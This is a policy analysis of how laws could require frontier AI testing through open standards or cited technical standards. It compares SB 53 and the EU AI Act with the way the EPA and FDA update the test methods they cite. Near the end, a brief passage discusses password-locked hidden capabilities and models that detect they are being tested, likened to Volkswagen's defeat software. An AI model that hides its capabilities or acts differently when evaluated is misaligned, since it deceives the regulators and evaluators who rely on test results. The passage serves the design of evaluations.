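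A food inspector who doubts a processor's plan can test the food for bacteria, using laboratory methods that the processor didn't choose. An AI regulator who doubts a developer's framework may have no equally trusted test for whether a model could help someone make a weapon. This is a problem for open standards, but also for precise rules, which are hard to write without such a test.

Another argument for flexible laws is that they produce the knowledge needed to write better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Ziosi and colleagues similarly see SB 53 as a way to avoid both a hasty rule that could entrench a bad policy and a long wait that could leave people exposed to serious risks. But knowledge accumulates only if developers disclose enough for their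 results to be compared. If one publishes a score and another writes that it "found no significant uplift", a legislature can't tell from the reports which test to require.

Laws of this form also have the practical advantage that legislatures can pass them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation. This fits Diver's observation that less specific laws are easier to agree on. However, agreement on such laws is weak evidence of how safe they make people.

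### When companies define compliance

Critics reply that the company an open standard was meant to restrain will usually decide what it means. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* explains how this happens. When a law uses a general term such as "accuracy" and no public body specifies what it means for an AI system, the provider has to write its own working definition and document its compliance. When a dispute reaches a regulator or court, that documentation may be the only detailed account of what the law requires.

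Just Security proposes a useful test of any AI rule, which is whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. SB 53 mostly fails because its main testing duty requires providers to follow their own frameworks. New York's law does a little better because it requires detail. Article 55 passes in principle because its standard, the state of the art, doesn't depend on one company, but it could fail in practice if a few companies determine that standard.

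The people affected by an AI system may have had no say in what counts as adequate testing. Just Security's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or defined adequate human review, so there was no external signal that might have forced a correction. A published limit would have helped only if someone had measured the errors and acted on them, but it would have given the families and their lawyers a standard to cite.

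More staff would not entirely solve the problem of expertise. According to Just Security, engineers think about how systems fail, lawyers think about responsibility and rights, and the two professions rarely overlap. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be accurate and open to effective human oversight, but it doesn't settle what to do when people can't oversee the most accurate system. Just Security recommends that technical and legal staff draft such provisions together.

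Open standards can also be unfair to companies, because a developer may not learn what was adequate until it faces a fine. This objection is weak against SB 53, since a developer can hardly complain that it had no notice of a framework it wrote itself. It is stronger against Article 55, although the Code tells developers which qualities the Commission will look for. Even a signatory can't be sure how much elicitation is enough. The EU gives developers less notice than the state laws do because it keeps control of the content instead of letting developers set it.

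Legislators and the public may want to see the content first, as Canada's experience shows. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, defined "high-impact" systems and the duties attached to them in general terms. A government department would have written the details later, without further debate in Parliament. Companies, unions, academics and civil-society groups objected that they couldn't evaluate a law whose detailed rules didn't exist yet. The bill died in 2025 when Parliament was prorogued, which ended all pending government bills, though Just Security attributes its failure to the missing details. The objection would apply less to a bill that set out the main testing duties and left only the protocols to a regulator.

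Colorado enacted an open standard in 2024. Its law on high-risk AI required developers and the organisations using their systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that met a list of more specific duties would be presumed to have taken such care. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026. Courts therefore could not apply the duty, or begin to settle what reasonable care meant, for two years after the law was enacted.

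Even when public bodies supply the content, they may do it late and then fail to update it. Congress banned discriminatory hiring practices in 1964 without defining a fair test, and federal agencies didn't provide the technical detail, including the four-fifths rule, until 1978. They wrote this guidance for pencil-and-paper tests, and Just Security notes that neither Congress nor the federal employment regulator has produced an equivalent for hiring software that uses machine learning.

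## How a private technical standard becomes law

Regulators who lack the time or expertise to write a test can cite someone else's. American agencies and the EU routinely do this with technical standards for products such as pipelines, toys and building materials, and some AI laws provide for it too. Depending on how a law refers to a standard, the reference can make every line of it binding or have almost no legal effect.

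When a law refers to a technical standard, the resulting duty may be precise or open. In *When Technical Standards Meet Administrative Law*, a guide for law teachers, Bremer points out that a technical standard can be either a rule or a standard as legal theorists use those terms. One document might fix the tasks, scoring and pass mark of a virology test, while another might tell developers to choose suitable tests and keep records.

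### The American route

Most technical standards start in a private organisation, such as ASTM International or the National Fire Protection Association. A committee drafts the text, outsiders comment, the committee answers objections, and its members vote. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines a fair process in its *Circular A-119*, last revised in 2016. The standards body must be open to all interested parties, and no single interest may dominate its decisions. It must give notice of meetings, allow time to review drafts and hear appeals about procedure. It must also reach consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

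These conditions stop one group from adopting a standard alone, but they may not stop it from blocking one. Suppose a committee on AI evaluation has 20 members, eight of them from AI developers, and needs 14 votes to adopt a standard (invented figures). The developers have too few votes to adopt a weak test by themselves, but if they all vote against a strict test, the other 12 members can't adopt it.

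A government laboratory can also run such a process. Under the procedures NIST (2025) adopted for its Information Technology Laboratory, outsiders have 30 days to comment on a proposed project, and the laboratory has another 30 days to answer written requests to discuss it. If an interested party in a World Trade Organization member country asks for more time to comment on the draft standard, the comment period must total at least 60 days, with exceptions for safety, health and the environment.

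The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires federal agencies to use consensus standards unless doing so is "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical". If an agency uses this exception, its head must explain the decision to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The exception is wide because OMB's definition of "impractical" includes using a standard that would fail to meet the agency's regulatory needs or be less useful than another one.

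If no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency can use a standard from elsewhere, ask a standards body to develop one, or write its own, possibly through an open and balanced process. A regulator of frontier models would probably have to choose among these options.

OMB also advises that primarily empirical methods of measurement or testing will ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that involve less objective factors. This suggests that a regulator imposing a testing mandate could cite a private protocol for scoring a model's answers but set the pass mark itself. Scoring is largely a technical question, while how much help with a weapon is too much is a question of public policy.

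### Only the dated edition becomes law

Suppose a consensus body publishes a 2027 edition of Virology Protocol 1, the invented test from draft (c), and an American regulator wants to require it. The regulator has to follow the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), the regulations in 1 CFR Part 51. When it proposes its rule, it must summarise the protocol and explain how interested people can get a copy.

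The regulator must ask the Director of the Federal Register for approval at least 20 working days before it submits the final rule for publication. The final rule has to identify the protocol by title, date, edition, author, publisher and number, and state that it is a requirement. The Director checks that the protocol is eligible and reasonably available to the people it affects, but the regulator judges whether it is a good test of virology.

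Once the Director approves, the protocol has the same legal status as if the regulator had printed it in full, according to the Office of the Federal Register. The approval covers only the 2027 edition, so if the standards body issues a 2028 edition that removes a faulty question, developers must still run the 2027 edition until the regulator amends the rule.

A law makes a static reference when it requires compliance with a specific edition of a standard. If it instead requires compliance with "the current edition", the reference is dynamic, and the standards body can change developers' legal duties just by publishing a new text.

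A static reference can go out of date, but it lets the regulator decide whether to adopt each new edition. OMB lets agencies decline one, for example if it raises costs without enough benefit. It also requires agencies to review their references periodically, and many commenters on its circular supported a review every three to five years. Many AI benchmarks would saturate before the first review. OMB recommends that agencies consider accepting other suitable standards as alternative ways to comply, which could let developers use a newer edition before the regulator formally adopts it.

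Federal agencies incorporate many standards by reference. In August 2026, NIST's *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* contained 20,071 records covering 8,463 different standards. Bremer took a figure of more than 17,000 from the same database in January 2018. The database omits some large categories that are mostly not private standards, such as the Federal Aviation Administration's orders to repair particular aircraft.

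### The limit on private lawmaking

Static references also help keep the practice constitutional. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set binding wages and hours for others. Private parties may still advise an agency that makes the final decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a communications subsidy scheme in which a private company prepares the financial projections, because the Federal Communications Commission keeps control of the result.

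With a static reference, the agency can read the finished text, invite comments and adopt it under its own authority. If the private body later revises the standard, the law doesn't change. With a dynamic reference, those revisions become law without the agency adopting them, and state courts have disagreed about whether this is allowed.

Pennsylvania's workers' compensation law once required doctors to rate an injured worker's impairment using the "most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association. A rating below 50% could limit how long the worker received benefits. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the state's Supreme Court held that the legislature had unconstitutionally handed over its lawmaking power, because the association could revise the guide however it liked. The legislature responded by naming a particular edition. In 1996, New Mexico's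 Supreme Court had upheld a reference to the latest edition of the same guide.

The Pennsylvania law resembled a testing mandate in which the legislature sets the pass mark and a private body controls the protocol. Suppose a law blocks models that score above 40% on Virology Protocol 1, and the private body then issues a new edition that replaces some tasks with harder ones. A model that scored 45% on the old edition might score 35% on the new one and pass, although neither the model nor the statute has changed. A regulator that sets its own pass mark also needs to control which edition applies.

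Static references solve the legal problem better than the practical one. An agency with few experts may be unable to tell where the text is weak and adopt whatever the committee wrote. Its final decision would then be only a formality.

### The European route

EU product laws usually set broad requirements and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but doesn't say how to measure either. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to fill in such details. For AI, these bodies are mainly CEN, which covers most industries, and CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering.

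The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the process. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021, and experts apply to join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings and point out problems in the drafts, but they don't write the standards. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the AI Act. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements.

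This citation creates a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the standard does not have to prove that its product meets the legal requirement, and an authority that disagrees has the burden of proof. Providers can comply in another way, but they then have to show that their product meets the requirement.

Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, applies this presumption to high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but only for the requirements that the standard covers. If the Commission cited a standard on adversarial testing, a frontier developer that followed it would be presumed to meet that part of Article 55, but would still have to show that its cybersecurity was adequate.

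In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a harmonised standard, which is written by a private body, is part of EU law. A builder had sued the supplier of crushed stone used under the floors of a Dublin youth centre after the building cracked. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for the stone, EN 13242. The Court of Justice could do so only if the standard counted as EU law.

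The Court of Justice held that the standard was part of EU law, because the Commission had initiated and monitored its development and it had legal effects only once its reference was published in the Official Journal. The Court also held that the standard's presumption did not decide whether the stone was of good enough quality under Irish contract law. Under this judgment, the Court can settle the meaning of a clause in a cited AI testing standard if authorities in two countries read it differently. The judgment also strengthened the argument for free public access to such standards.

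In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that an EU institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, subject to supervision. Defenders of the standards system can partly answer the objection that private bodies are making law, because the Commission requests the standard and checks the final text, and companies may choose not to follow it. That answer is weaker after *James Elliott*, in which the Court treated a standard as part of EU law even though it was voluntary.

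### When the standards bodies don't deliver

The European Commission can write its own technical requirements, called common specifications, if the usual process fails. According to its *Article 41* page, the Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard. The standards bodies must then have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request, or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. The Commission must also show that it has not cited a suitable standard and is unlikely to do so within a reasonable period.

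Common specifications create the same presumption as harmonised standards, but a provider that doesn't follow them must justify its alternative as at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the corresponding specifications. Under a recital to the AI Act, in the copy published by Springlex (2024), the Commission should consider whether a standard is late because it is technically complex before adopting common specifications. Standards for AI evaluation are likely to be complex, so the recital could delay common specifications when a regulator most needs them.

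Article 41 gives the European Commission no quick way to impose a protocol for testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities under Article 55, because a request for standards must fail first. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, all for high-risk systems such as hiring software, and these systems were still the focus of standards work in May 2026.

### How strong a reference should be

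The table ranks four kinds of reference from strongest to weakest, using Virology Protocol 1 as the cited document. In each case, the developer would prefer to run a different test.

| Kind of reference | Example | Can the developer use a different test? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | US regulation that incorporates the 2027 edition | No, unless the regulation allows alternatives |
| Comply or justify | EU common specifications | Yes, if it justifies the test as at least equivalent |
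| Optional safe path | EU harmonised standard | Yes, but it loses the presumption of conformity |
| Duty to consider | California's SB 53 | Yes, if this is consistent with its own framework |

A law's reference to a standard can have more force in practice than it does legally. For example, small companies may follow an optional standard because arguing for an alternative would cost too much.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives technical standards relatively little legal force, because a developer can describe its approach to national and international standards without committing to any of them. The bill's opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law doesn't name a technical standard. ARI wants a federal law to go further by letting agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards.

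How much legal force a technical standard should have depends partly on how good it is. If the law requires a poor test, every developer wastes effort on it, but the regulator can still demand other tests if the law allows. Making the same test optional but presuming that developers who pass it comply could do more harm, because the regulator would then have to prove that a model is dangerous despite its result. While a test is immature, a regulator may do better to require it as a minimum and state that passing doesn't prove compliance. That would give outsiders comparable results without protecting developers who do nothing else.

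### What there is to cite

Whether any of this helps with AI evaluation depends on what the standards bodies have written. Many of their documents on AI concern management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records that an organisation uses to control its work. A test protocol has a different purpose, which is to produce a result about a model or product. These are some of the main candidates for citation:

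| Document | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Management system | How an organisation governs its development and use of AI |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Management guidance | Activities for identifying, measuring and reducing risks |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) | Measurement method | How to assess the performance of software that sorts things into classes |
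| NIST's draft guide on automated benchmarks (2026) | Testing guidance | Good practice for automated benchmarks |
| European drafts for high-risk systems | Mixed | Ten areas, including risk management, accuracy and robustness |

ISO/IEC 42001, from the two main international standards bodies, is the easiest to cite because it contains requirements that an auditor can check. But it leaves each organisation to decide what to measure and how, so much of this technical standard is, in legal terms, an open standard. A company could be certified under it and still release a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, because the certificate covers the company's management and not the model's abilities.

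The European Commission won't rely on ISO/IEC 42001 even for quality management. According to its FAQ, the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality-management system that the AI Act requires, so the Commission has asked for a new European standard.

ISO/IEC TS 4213 is closer to a test protocol. For hiring software that sorts applicants into those to interview and those to reject, a regulator could use it to require vendors to calculate error rates in the same way. Someone would still have to decide which applicants the software should have selected and what error rate is acceptable. The European standards on accuracy and robustness may face a similar limit, because one pass mark could hardly suit all high-risk systems, which range from hiring tools to credit scoring.

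ISO and IEC have also been developing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI, with a planned part on red-teaming. An auditor could use general guidance on red-teaming to check whether a team planned and recorded its work properly. To conclude that a model is safe enough, the auditor would also need agreed tasks, a minimum level of effort to draw out the model's capabilities, and a pass mark.

NIST's draft guide on benchmarks is useful to evaluators, but it is government guidance that no consensus body has voted on. NIST has tried to speed up that step with its "zero drafts" project, in which it writes early texts, including one on AI testing, for standards bodies to start from. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, also evaluates models itself. In 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.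 Other evaluators can get ideas from such a report, but it isn't written as instructions that a law could require them to follow.

None of these documents could replace Virology Protocol 1 in draft (c). A legislature could now cite a management standard for frontier developers, and perhaps a measurement method for hiring software. For dangerous capabilities, it would have to commission a protocol or let a regulator write one.

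### Evaluations with borrowed authority

Abdu and Jacobs object to treating a popular benchmark as an agreed protocol, which is tempting when no such protocol exists. They argue that this reverses the usual order in other technical fields, where experts agree on a standard and evaluators then test products against it. In AI, the benchmark often comes first and takes the place of the agreement.

The debate about what to measure gets lost. A test of fairness has to define unfair treatment, and a test of safety has to choose which harms to include. Abdu and Jacobs want experts on those harms and people affected by AI systems to take part in these decisions. They complain that companies instead present the ability to build a benchmark as proof of expertise in its subject. OpenAI, for example, describes itself as "leading the way in safety" and cites its work on child safety, bias and elections.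 Skill in training language models doesn't answer the questions these subjects raise.

Abdu and Jacobs also argue that comparing AI with better-established fields can help companies delay regulation. Their example is Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who contrasted the young science of AI testing with the testing of cars and aeroplanes and asked for more funding for measurement. They interpret this as a case for postponing regulation and keeping industry experts at its centre. The passage they quote also supports a milder reading, since Amodei wanted the research so that a testing regime would work. Anthropic has since proposed its own legislation.

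Defenders of current practice can reply that a committee can't sensibly standardise a method until people have tried several and learned how they fail. The faults in SWE-bench Verified, for instance, became clear after developers had used it widely. Requiring consensus first could leave regulators without results for years, and might entrench a poor method.

A consensus process doesn't guarantee independence. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that critics have long complained of industry's outsized role in standards bodies, and that powerful companies may favour complex standards to keep competitors out. Since around the 1980s, some companies have also formed small consortia that work faster by leaving out other interests. Abdu and Jacobs therefore accept that making evaluations more like standards would not be enough to solve the problem. They want policymakers to ensure that somebody represents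 the public interest when experts design evaluations and standards.

The reply is convincing for research, where anyone can ignore a bad benchmark, but weaker once a score can block a product or protect a company from enforcement. Before giving a benchmark legal force, a regulator could use the questions in OMB's circular to check who was able to take part, whether one interest dominated, how its developers dealt with objections, and whether knowledge has advanced since it was written. A benchmark that one developer designed alone and used on its own models would do badly on most of these, even if its test questions were excellent.

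## Environmental and medical-device law: keeping cited test methods current

Once a law cites a test method, someone has to replace the citation when a better method appears. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have done this for decades. Some replacements took weeks and others took years, depending partly on the legal procedure and partly on what the method measures.

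### Investigating contaminated land

Under CERCLA, the American law on contaminated sites, people who buy polluted land can become liable for cleaning it up. They can protect themselves by making "all appropriate inquiries" into the land's past ownership and uses before the purchase. That phrase is an open standard. In 2002 Congress told the EPA to spell out what it required, and the agency did so in a 2005 regulation. Buyers can follow the regulation or use E1527, an ASTM International standard for assessing a site's history.

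The regulation cites E1527 by edition, so the EPA has to amend it whenever ASTM revises the standard. ASTM published the 2021 edition in November 2021, according to the engineering firm Langan's *EPA Recognizes ASTM International E1527-21 Standard Practice as Satisfying “All Appropriate Inquiries”* (2022). In March 2022 the EPA tried a shortcut called a direct final rule, which takes effect automatically unless someone objects. *The Phase One Standard Used for CERCLA Defenses Will Stay the Same*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, explains that the rule would have accepted both the 2013 and 2021 editions from 13 May.

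Environmental lawyers and the US Chamber of Commerce objected to the rule, according to Taft's *EPA Withdraws Direct Final Rule for Standards and Practices*, and the EPA withdrew it on 2 May. Keeping both editions may have seemed cautious, since nobody would have had to change how they worked.

The EPA's *Standards and Practices for All Appropriate Inquiries* (2022) summarises the 13 comments the agency received. Most commenters supported adding the 2021 edition of the ASTM standard, but several opposed keeping the 2013 edition. They pointed out that ASTM would stop supplying the 2013 edition and that the 2021 edition now described customary business practice. Buyers would also have had to compare bids from consultants working to different editions. The EPA agreed to drop the 2013 edition after a year. It published the final rule on 15 December 2022, effective 13 February 2023.

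The EPA's notice counts that year from publication in some places and, in another, from the date the rule took effect two months later. A legal summary on JD Supra uses the later date and gives 13 February 2024 as the old edition's expiry date. Counting from publication, the edition would have expired two months earlier, so a buyer with a 2013-edition assessment completed in January 2024 would have needed to know which date was right.

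The replacement took 15 months from ASTM's publication, and the objections added nine of them. An objection doesn't have to cause that long a delay. In the EPA's *Amendment to Standards and Practices for All Appropriate Inquiries* (2017), the agency withdrew a direct final rule on a related standard for forests and rural land and adopted the new edition the same day, less than three months after its first attempt to do so.

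The delay over E1527 probably did little harm, because nobody has to use the standard and the EPA saw no legally significant differences between it and the regulation. But the agency also used the standard's optional status to avoid discussing its content. One commenter complained that the new edition's reference to "emerging contaminants" went beyond the regulation and could expose landowners to liability too early. Two others wanted changes to the text, such as different definitions. The EPA replied that the standard was not an EPA regulation and that requests to modify it should go to ASTM. That answer is fair if people can ignore the standard, but if lenders and consultants all expect it, a landowner who dislikes a definition has no public official to persuade.

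### Two routes for water tests

Factories and sewage works that discharge wastewater under a federal permit must measure pollutants with methods the EPA has approved. If the EPA has not approved a method for a pollutant, a permit applicant can generally use any suitable method and describe it to the permitting authority, which judges whether it is good enough. An open standard therefore applies until there is a precise rule.

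The Clean Water Act requires the EPA to propose each method, take comments and issue a final rule. The EPA's *How to Get Methods Approved* explains that separate rules for every method would take too many resources, so the agency combines methods into periodic packages. It has issued 23 since 1973, according to the EPA's *CWA Methods Regulatory History*. A developer whose method just misses one package has to wait for the next, and recent gaps have been long: about five years from 2007 to 2012, another five to 2017, nearly four to 2021 and three to 2024.

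The EPA proposed the 2024 package in February 2023 and received 20 comments, all of which supported approving every method. The package still took 16 months to come into force, in June 2024. The EPA's *Clean Water Act Methods Update Rule for the Analysis of Effluent* (2024) also completes, three years late, the incorporation by reference of the methods added in 2021, which the agency admits it had failed to finish. The EPA proposed the next package, which includes a method for measuring 40 PFAS compounds (a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals), in January 2025. The agency's *Methods Update Rules* page still listed the package as a proposal in February 2026.

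Congress gave the EPA a quicker way to approve test methods for drinking water. The EPA's *Expedited Drinking Water Analytical Method Approval Requirements* page lists three conditions. Federal rules must require water suppliers to monitor the contaminant, the EPA must already have approved at least one method for it by ordinary rulemaking, and the new method must be equally effective. The EPA can then approve the method by publishing a notice, without a comment period. Suppliers can use the new method from the day the notice is published or keep using an old one.

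The EPA (2024) approved 93 methods in a single notice. Ninety came from the 2023 edition of a laboratory handbook, and the changes were mainly editorial, such as corrections and clearer instructions. A comment period is least useful for updates like these.

The quicker route can still be slow for new technology. The EPA's *Expedited Approval of Alternative Test Procedures for the Analysis of Contaminants* (2025) approved an electronic chlorine sensor from e-sens in January 2025, 13 months after the date on the company's validation report. There were no public comments to answer, so much of that time presumably went on technical review and internal clearance. Removing a legal step doesn't help much if the agency still has to assess whether the method works.

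Laboratories can also make some changes to approved wastewater methods without applying for approval. Under *40 CFR § 136.6* (2011), a modified method has equivalent performance if its results meet the approved method's quality-control criteria. In 2012 the EPA added examples of permitted changes, which reduced the need for applications when the underlying chemistry and measuring technique stayed the same. An AI law could similarly let evaluators update the software that runs a benchmark without approval, but require approval for new questions.

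### How the EPA tests equivalence

Drinking-water regulation depends on deciding when one test method is as good as another. The EPA's *Protocol for the Evaluation of Alternate Test Procedures* (2023) sets out how the agency decides this for chemical contaminants.

A developer applies to the EPA and explains why the new method is wanted, such as for lower cost or less hazardous waste. If the EPA accepts the application, the developer writes a study plan and gets it approved before starting. The plan must identify steps that could go wrong, such as a reaction that works only within a narrow range of acidity. Independent laboratories then run the method, and the developer compares its performance with that of an approved reference method. The EPA reviews the results and decides whether to recommend approval. Developers can keep some business information confidential, but not the method itself.

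Laboratories can check the results because they know what is in some of the samples. They add a measured amount of the contaminant to water and see how much of it the method finds:

recovery = (result with the added amount − result without it) / amount added

Suppose an alternative method measures 2 micrograms of a contaminant per litre of tap water. A chemist adds another 10 micrograms per litre, and the method now measures 11.8. The recovery is (11.8 − 2) / 10, or 98%. Repeating the measurement shows how much the results vary. If the approved method recovers 97% with similar variation, that is good evidence that the two methods are equivalent.

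The amounts the laboratories add to the water must include concentrations above and below the legal limit, since errors around the limit can change whether a supplier complies. The laboratories also test difficult water, such as hard groundwater or water with a lot of organic matter. If the method offers a choice of two preservatives, they have to test both. e-sens supplied results for its chlorine sensor from three laboratories, using three kinds of groundwater and three kinds of surface water.

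The EPA decides outside this procedure whether the legal limit protects people's health, which keeps the question of equivalence narrow enough for chemists to answer.

### When the method defines the result

The procedure works because a glass of water contains a definite amount of chlorine, whatever method is used to measure it. But some legal limits apply to what the EPA calls "method-defined" quantities, which don't exist independently of the test. One is "oil and grease", a mixture that can include motor oil, cooking fat, soap and wax in proportions that vary between factories. In practice it means whatever the approved method extracts from the water.

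The approved method extracted the material with the solvent hexane, and the laboratory then weighed it. ASTM offered an alternative, D7575, that catches the material on a membrane and measures it with infrared light. It needs no solvent, so it produces less hazardous waste and doesn't expose laboratory staff to one. The EPA described D7575 in a 2010 proposal but did not propose approving it. The agency reconsidered after receiving more data, then refused nationwide approval in March 2013.

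In *Guidelines Establishing Test Procedures for the Analysis of Pollutants* (2013), the EPA's main concern about the new method, D7575, was that a factory could move in or out of compliance just by changing methods. The agency still calls D7575 a good method in its own right, with recovery and precision as good as or better than the approved method's within its range. The two methods' results were generally very close across 13 types of wastewater, but they were not statistically comparable. Hundreds of thousands of permits contained limits for oil and grease, and 13 samples could not represent them all.

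About two-thirds of the 106 commenters opposed approving D7575. The EPA considered a compromise that would have let a permit holder use it after comparing both methods on its own wastewater. State officials replied that reviewing the comparisons would be a huge burden, and many public sewage works lacked the staff and expertise to run them. The agency instead invited permit holders to apply to its regional offices for case-by-case approval. It also acknowledged that a blanket ban on new techniques for method-defined quantities would leave little room for technology to improve.

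The EPA once had to make such a change because its test for oil and grease used Freon, which an international treaty banned to protect the ozone layer. After years of side-by-side studies, the agency found no replacement solvent that gave statistically comparable results. It chose hexane, which extracted 96% as much material as Freon overall, and let permitting authorities work out a conversion factor for an individual discharger and adjust that discharger's limit.

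Suppose a factory has a limit of 10 milligrams per litre and its wastewater measures 10.2 with Freon. If hexane extracts 96% as much, the new result is about 9.8, and the factory complies without having cleaned anything. Lowering its limit to 9.6 would keep the law as strict as before. (The factory is invented.)

Toxicity tests, which expose living things to wastewater, have caused even more trouble. A laboratory puts minnows or water fleas in the water and records how many die or fail to grow or reproduce, rather than measuring one chemical. The EPA approved a set of these tests in 1995 and was sued. As part of a settlement, it ran an extensive study in multiple laboratories, and in November 2002 it ratified ten methods and withdrew two. The EPA has no protocol for reviewing alternatives to these tests.

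### Recognised standards for medical devices

The FDA avoids much of this procedure by keeping a list of technical standards. Under a 1997 law, manufacturers may use standards the agency recognises to meet some of the requirements for getting a device onto the market (RAPS, *FDA Modifies List of Standards*). Anyone can ask the agency to recognise a standard, and it must answer within 60 days, with reasons. The list contains well over a thousand standards, on subjects from electrical safety to sterilisation.

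A manufacturer that wants to use a recognised standard tests its device against it and submits a declaration of conformity. The FDA can ask for the test data and reject the declaration if the data don't support it or if the standard doesn't apply to that device. The declaration replaces some of the evidence the manufacturer would otherwise submit, but only on the points the standard covers. For example, an infusion pump could meet the electrical standard and still deliver the wrong dose. A manufacturer can also ignore the standard and prove safety in another way.

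The FDA can update its list of recognized standards without issuing a new regulation. Changes apply as soon as the agency publishes them, and people can comment at any time, according to the FDA's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number*. The agency published list number 62 in June 2024 and number 65 in February 2026. Number 65 has 31 additions and more than 75 modifications, including new standards on the cybersecurity of health software, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Updates Recognized Standards List*.

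The FDA can also recognise part of a standard. In November 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition of ISO 10993-1, which covers whether the materials in a device could harm the body. The FDA recognised it in May 2026 but excluded a clause on estimating biological risk and a phrase about consumer products, according to the consultancy Freyr Solutions' *United States Revises FDA Recognition for ISO 10993-1 Medical Device Standard*. A regulator that can recognise only whole documents has to accept a standard's bad clauses to use the rest.

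When a new edition of a standard replaces an old one, the FDA usually accepts both for a time. It recognised the 2019 edition of ISO 14971, on risk management, in the month ISO published it, and accepted declarations of conformity to the previous edition for another three years. This overlap causes less confusion than the one with E1527 because the agency sets an end date from the start. The overlap also spares a company halfway through developing a device from repeating its work.

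### A binding citation and a slow list

The FDA gave up this flexibility in its quality regulation for device manufacturers. Since 2 February 2026, that regulation has incorporated ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for quality-management systems, and manufacturers must comply with it and some FDA additions. The regulation refers only to the 2016 edition, so if ISO issues a new one, a company that sells in several countries could have to follow both editions at once.

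The FDA proposed the change in February 2022, issued the final rule two years later and gave manufacturers another two years to prepare. Switching to a new edition should be quicker, because this rule replaced the agency's own 1996 regulation. ISO 13485 changes slowly, with editions in 1996, 2003 and 2016. A binding citation causes fewer problems when the document describes records, responsibilities and internal checks than when it contains a test that researchers improve every year. Inspectors also benefit from one set of requirements for every manufacturer.

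An optional list can also be slow to update, as the EU's has been. When the EU's current Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021, the European Commission had not cited any harmonised standards under it. The Commission cited the first five that July and had cited 14 by January 2022, although it had asked the European standards bodies for more than 200. It has added others in small batches since.

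The FDA recognised ISO 14971:2019 within weeks of publication, whereas the Commission cited the European version only in May 2022, after it had gained its annexes on EU law and passed the Commission's check. Because manufacturers could use the standard in the meantime, the delay did less harm than it would have for a compulsory test. But using it did not give them the presumption of conformity, so companies and their assessors were left to argue about whether the standard was enough.

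| Standard and jurisdiction | Kind of citation | Published | Citation in effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971:2019, US | Optional, by listing | December 2019 | December 2019 | Less than a month |
| ISO 10993-1:2025, US | Optional and partial, by listing | November 2025 | May 2026 | 6 months |
| ASTM E1527-21, US | Optional, by regulation | November 2021 | February 2023 | 15 months |
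| ISO 14971:2019, EU | Optional, by listing | December 2019 | May 2022 | 29 months |
| ISO 13485:2016, US | Binding, by regulation | March 2016 | February 2026 | Nearly 10 years |

### What AI evaluation could borrow

Agencies updated test methods fastest when they had the expertise to judge a new method, could accept it without issuing a new regulation, and left its use optional. To approve a new drinking-water method, they also needed an existing one to compare it with. AI regulators could copy the legal arrangements fairly easily. A statute could let an agency list accepted test protocols, recognise only parts of them, and set an end date for each old edition.

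The expertise is harder to supply. Judging a new protocol for testing models on biological weapons would take people who understand both virology and language models and have enough model access to run the old and new protocols side by side. The UK's AI Security Institute and the American CAISI have some of these people, but neither keeps a list of tests with legal force. The EU's 36-person evaluation unit would have to fit this work around its enforcement duties.

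Comparing measurements is the hardest part. For hiring software, a regulator can come close to the EPA's method by giving two audit programs the same invented records of 100 men and 100 women, with known selection rates, and checking that both report an impact ratio of 0.60. The regulator knows the correct answer because the law defines the ratio by a formula.

Evaluators can do something similar with an AI model, although they can't add a measured amount of dangerous capability. They can train the model to have a particular skill and hide it unless the user enters a password, then check whether a test finds the skill. This would expose tests that miss even planted skills. But a test that finds planted skills may still miss those a model picked up by itself, just as a method that works in purified water may fail in hard groundwater. AI testing also has a problem that chlorine testing doesn't,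 because some models can detect that they are being tested, as Volkswagen's software did.

A score on a dangerous-capability test is therefore more like oil and grease than like chlorine. OpenAI and Meta have different versions of ProtocolQA, and a model could reach a 40% pass mark on one but not the other. It may not make sense to ask which score is the true one, because neither version measures how much the model would help a real attacker.

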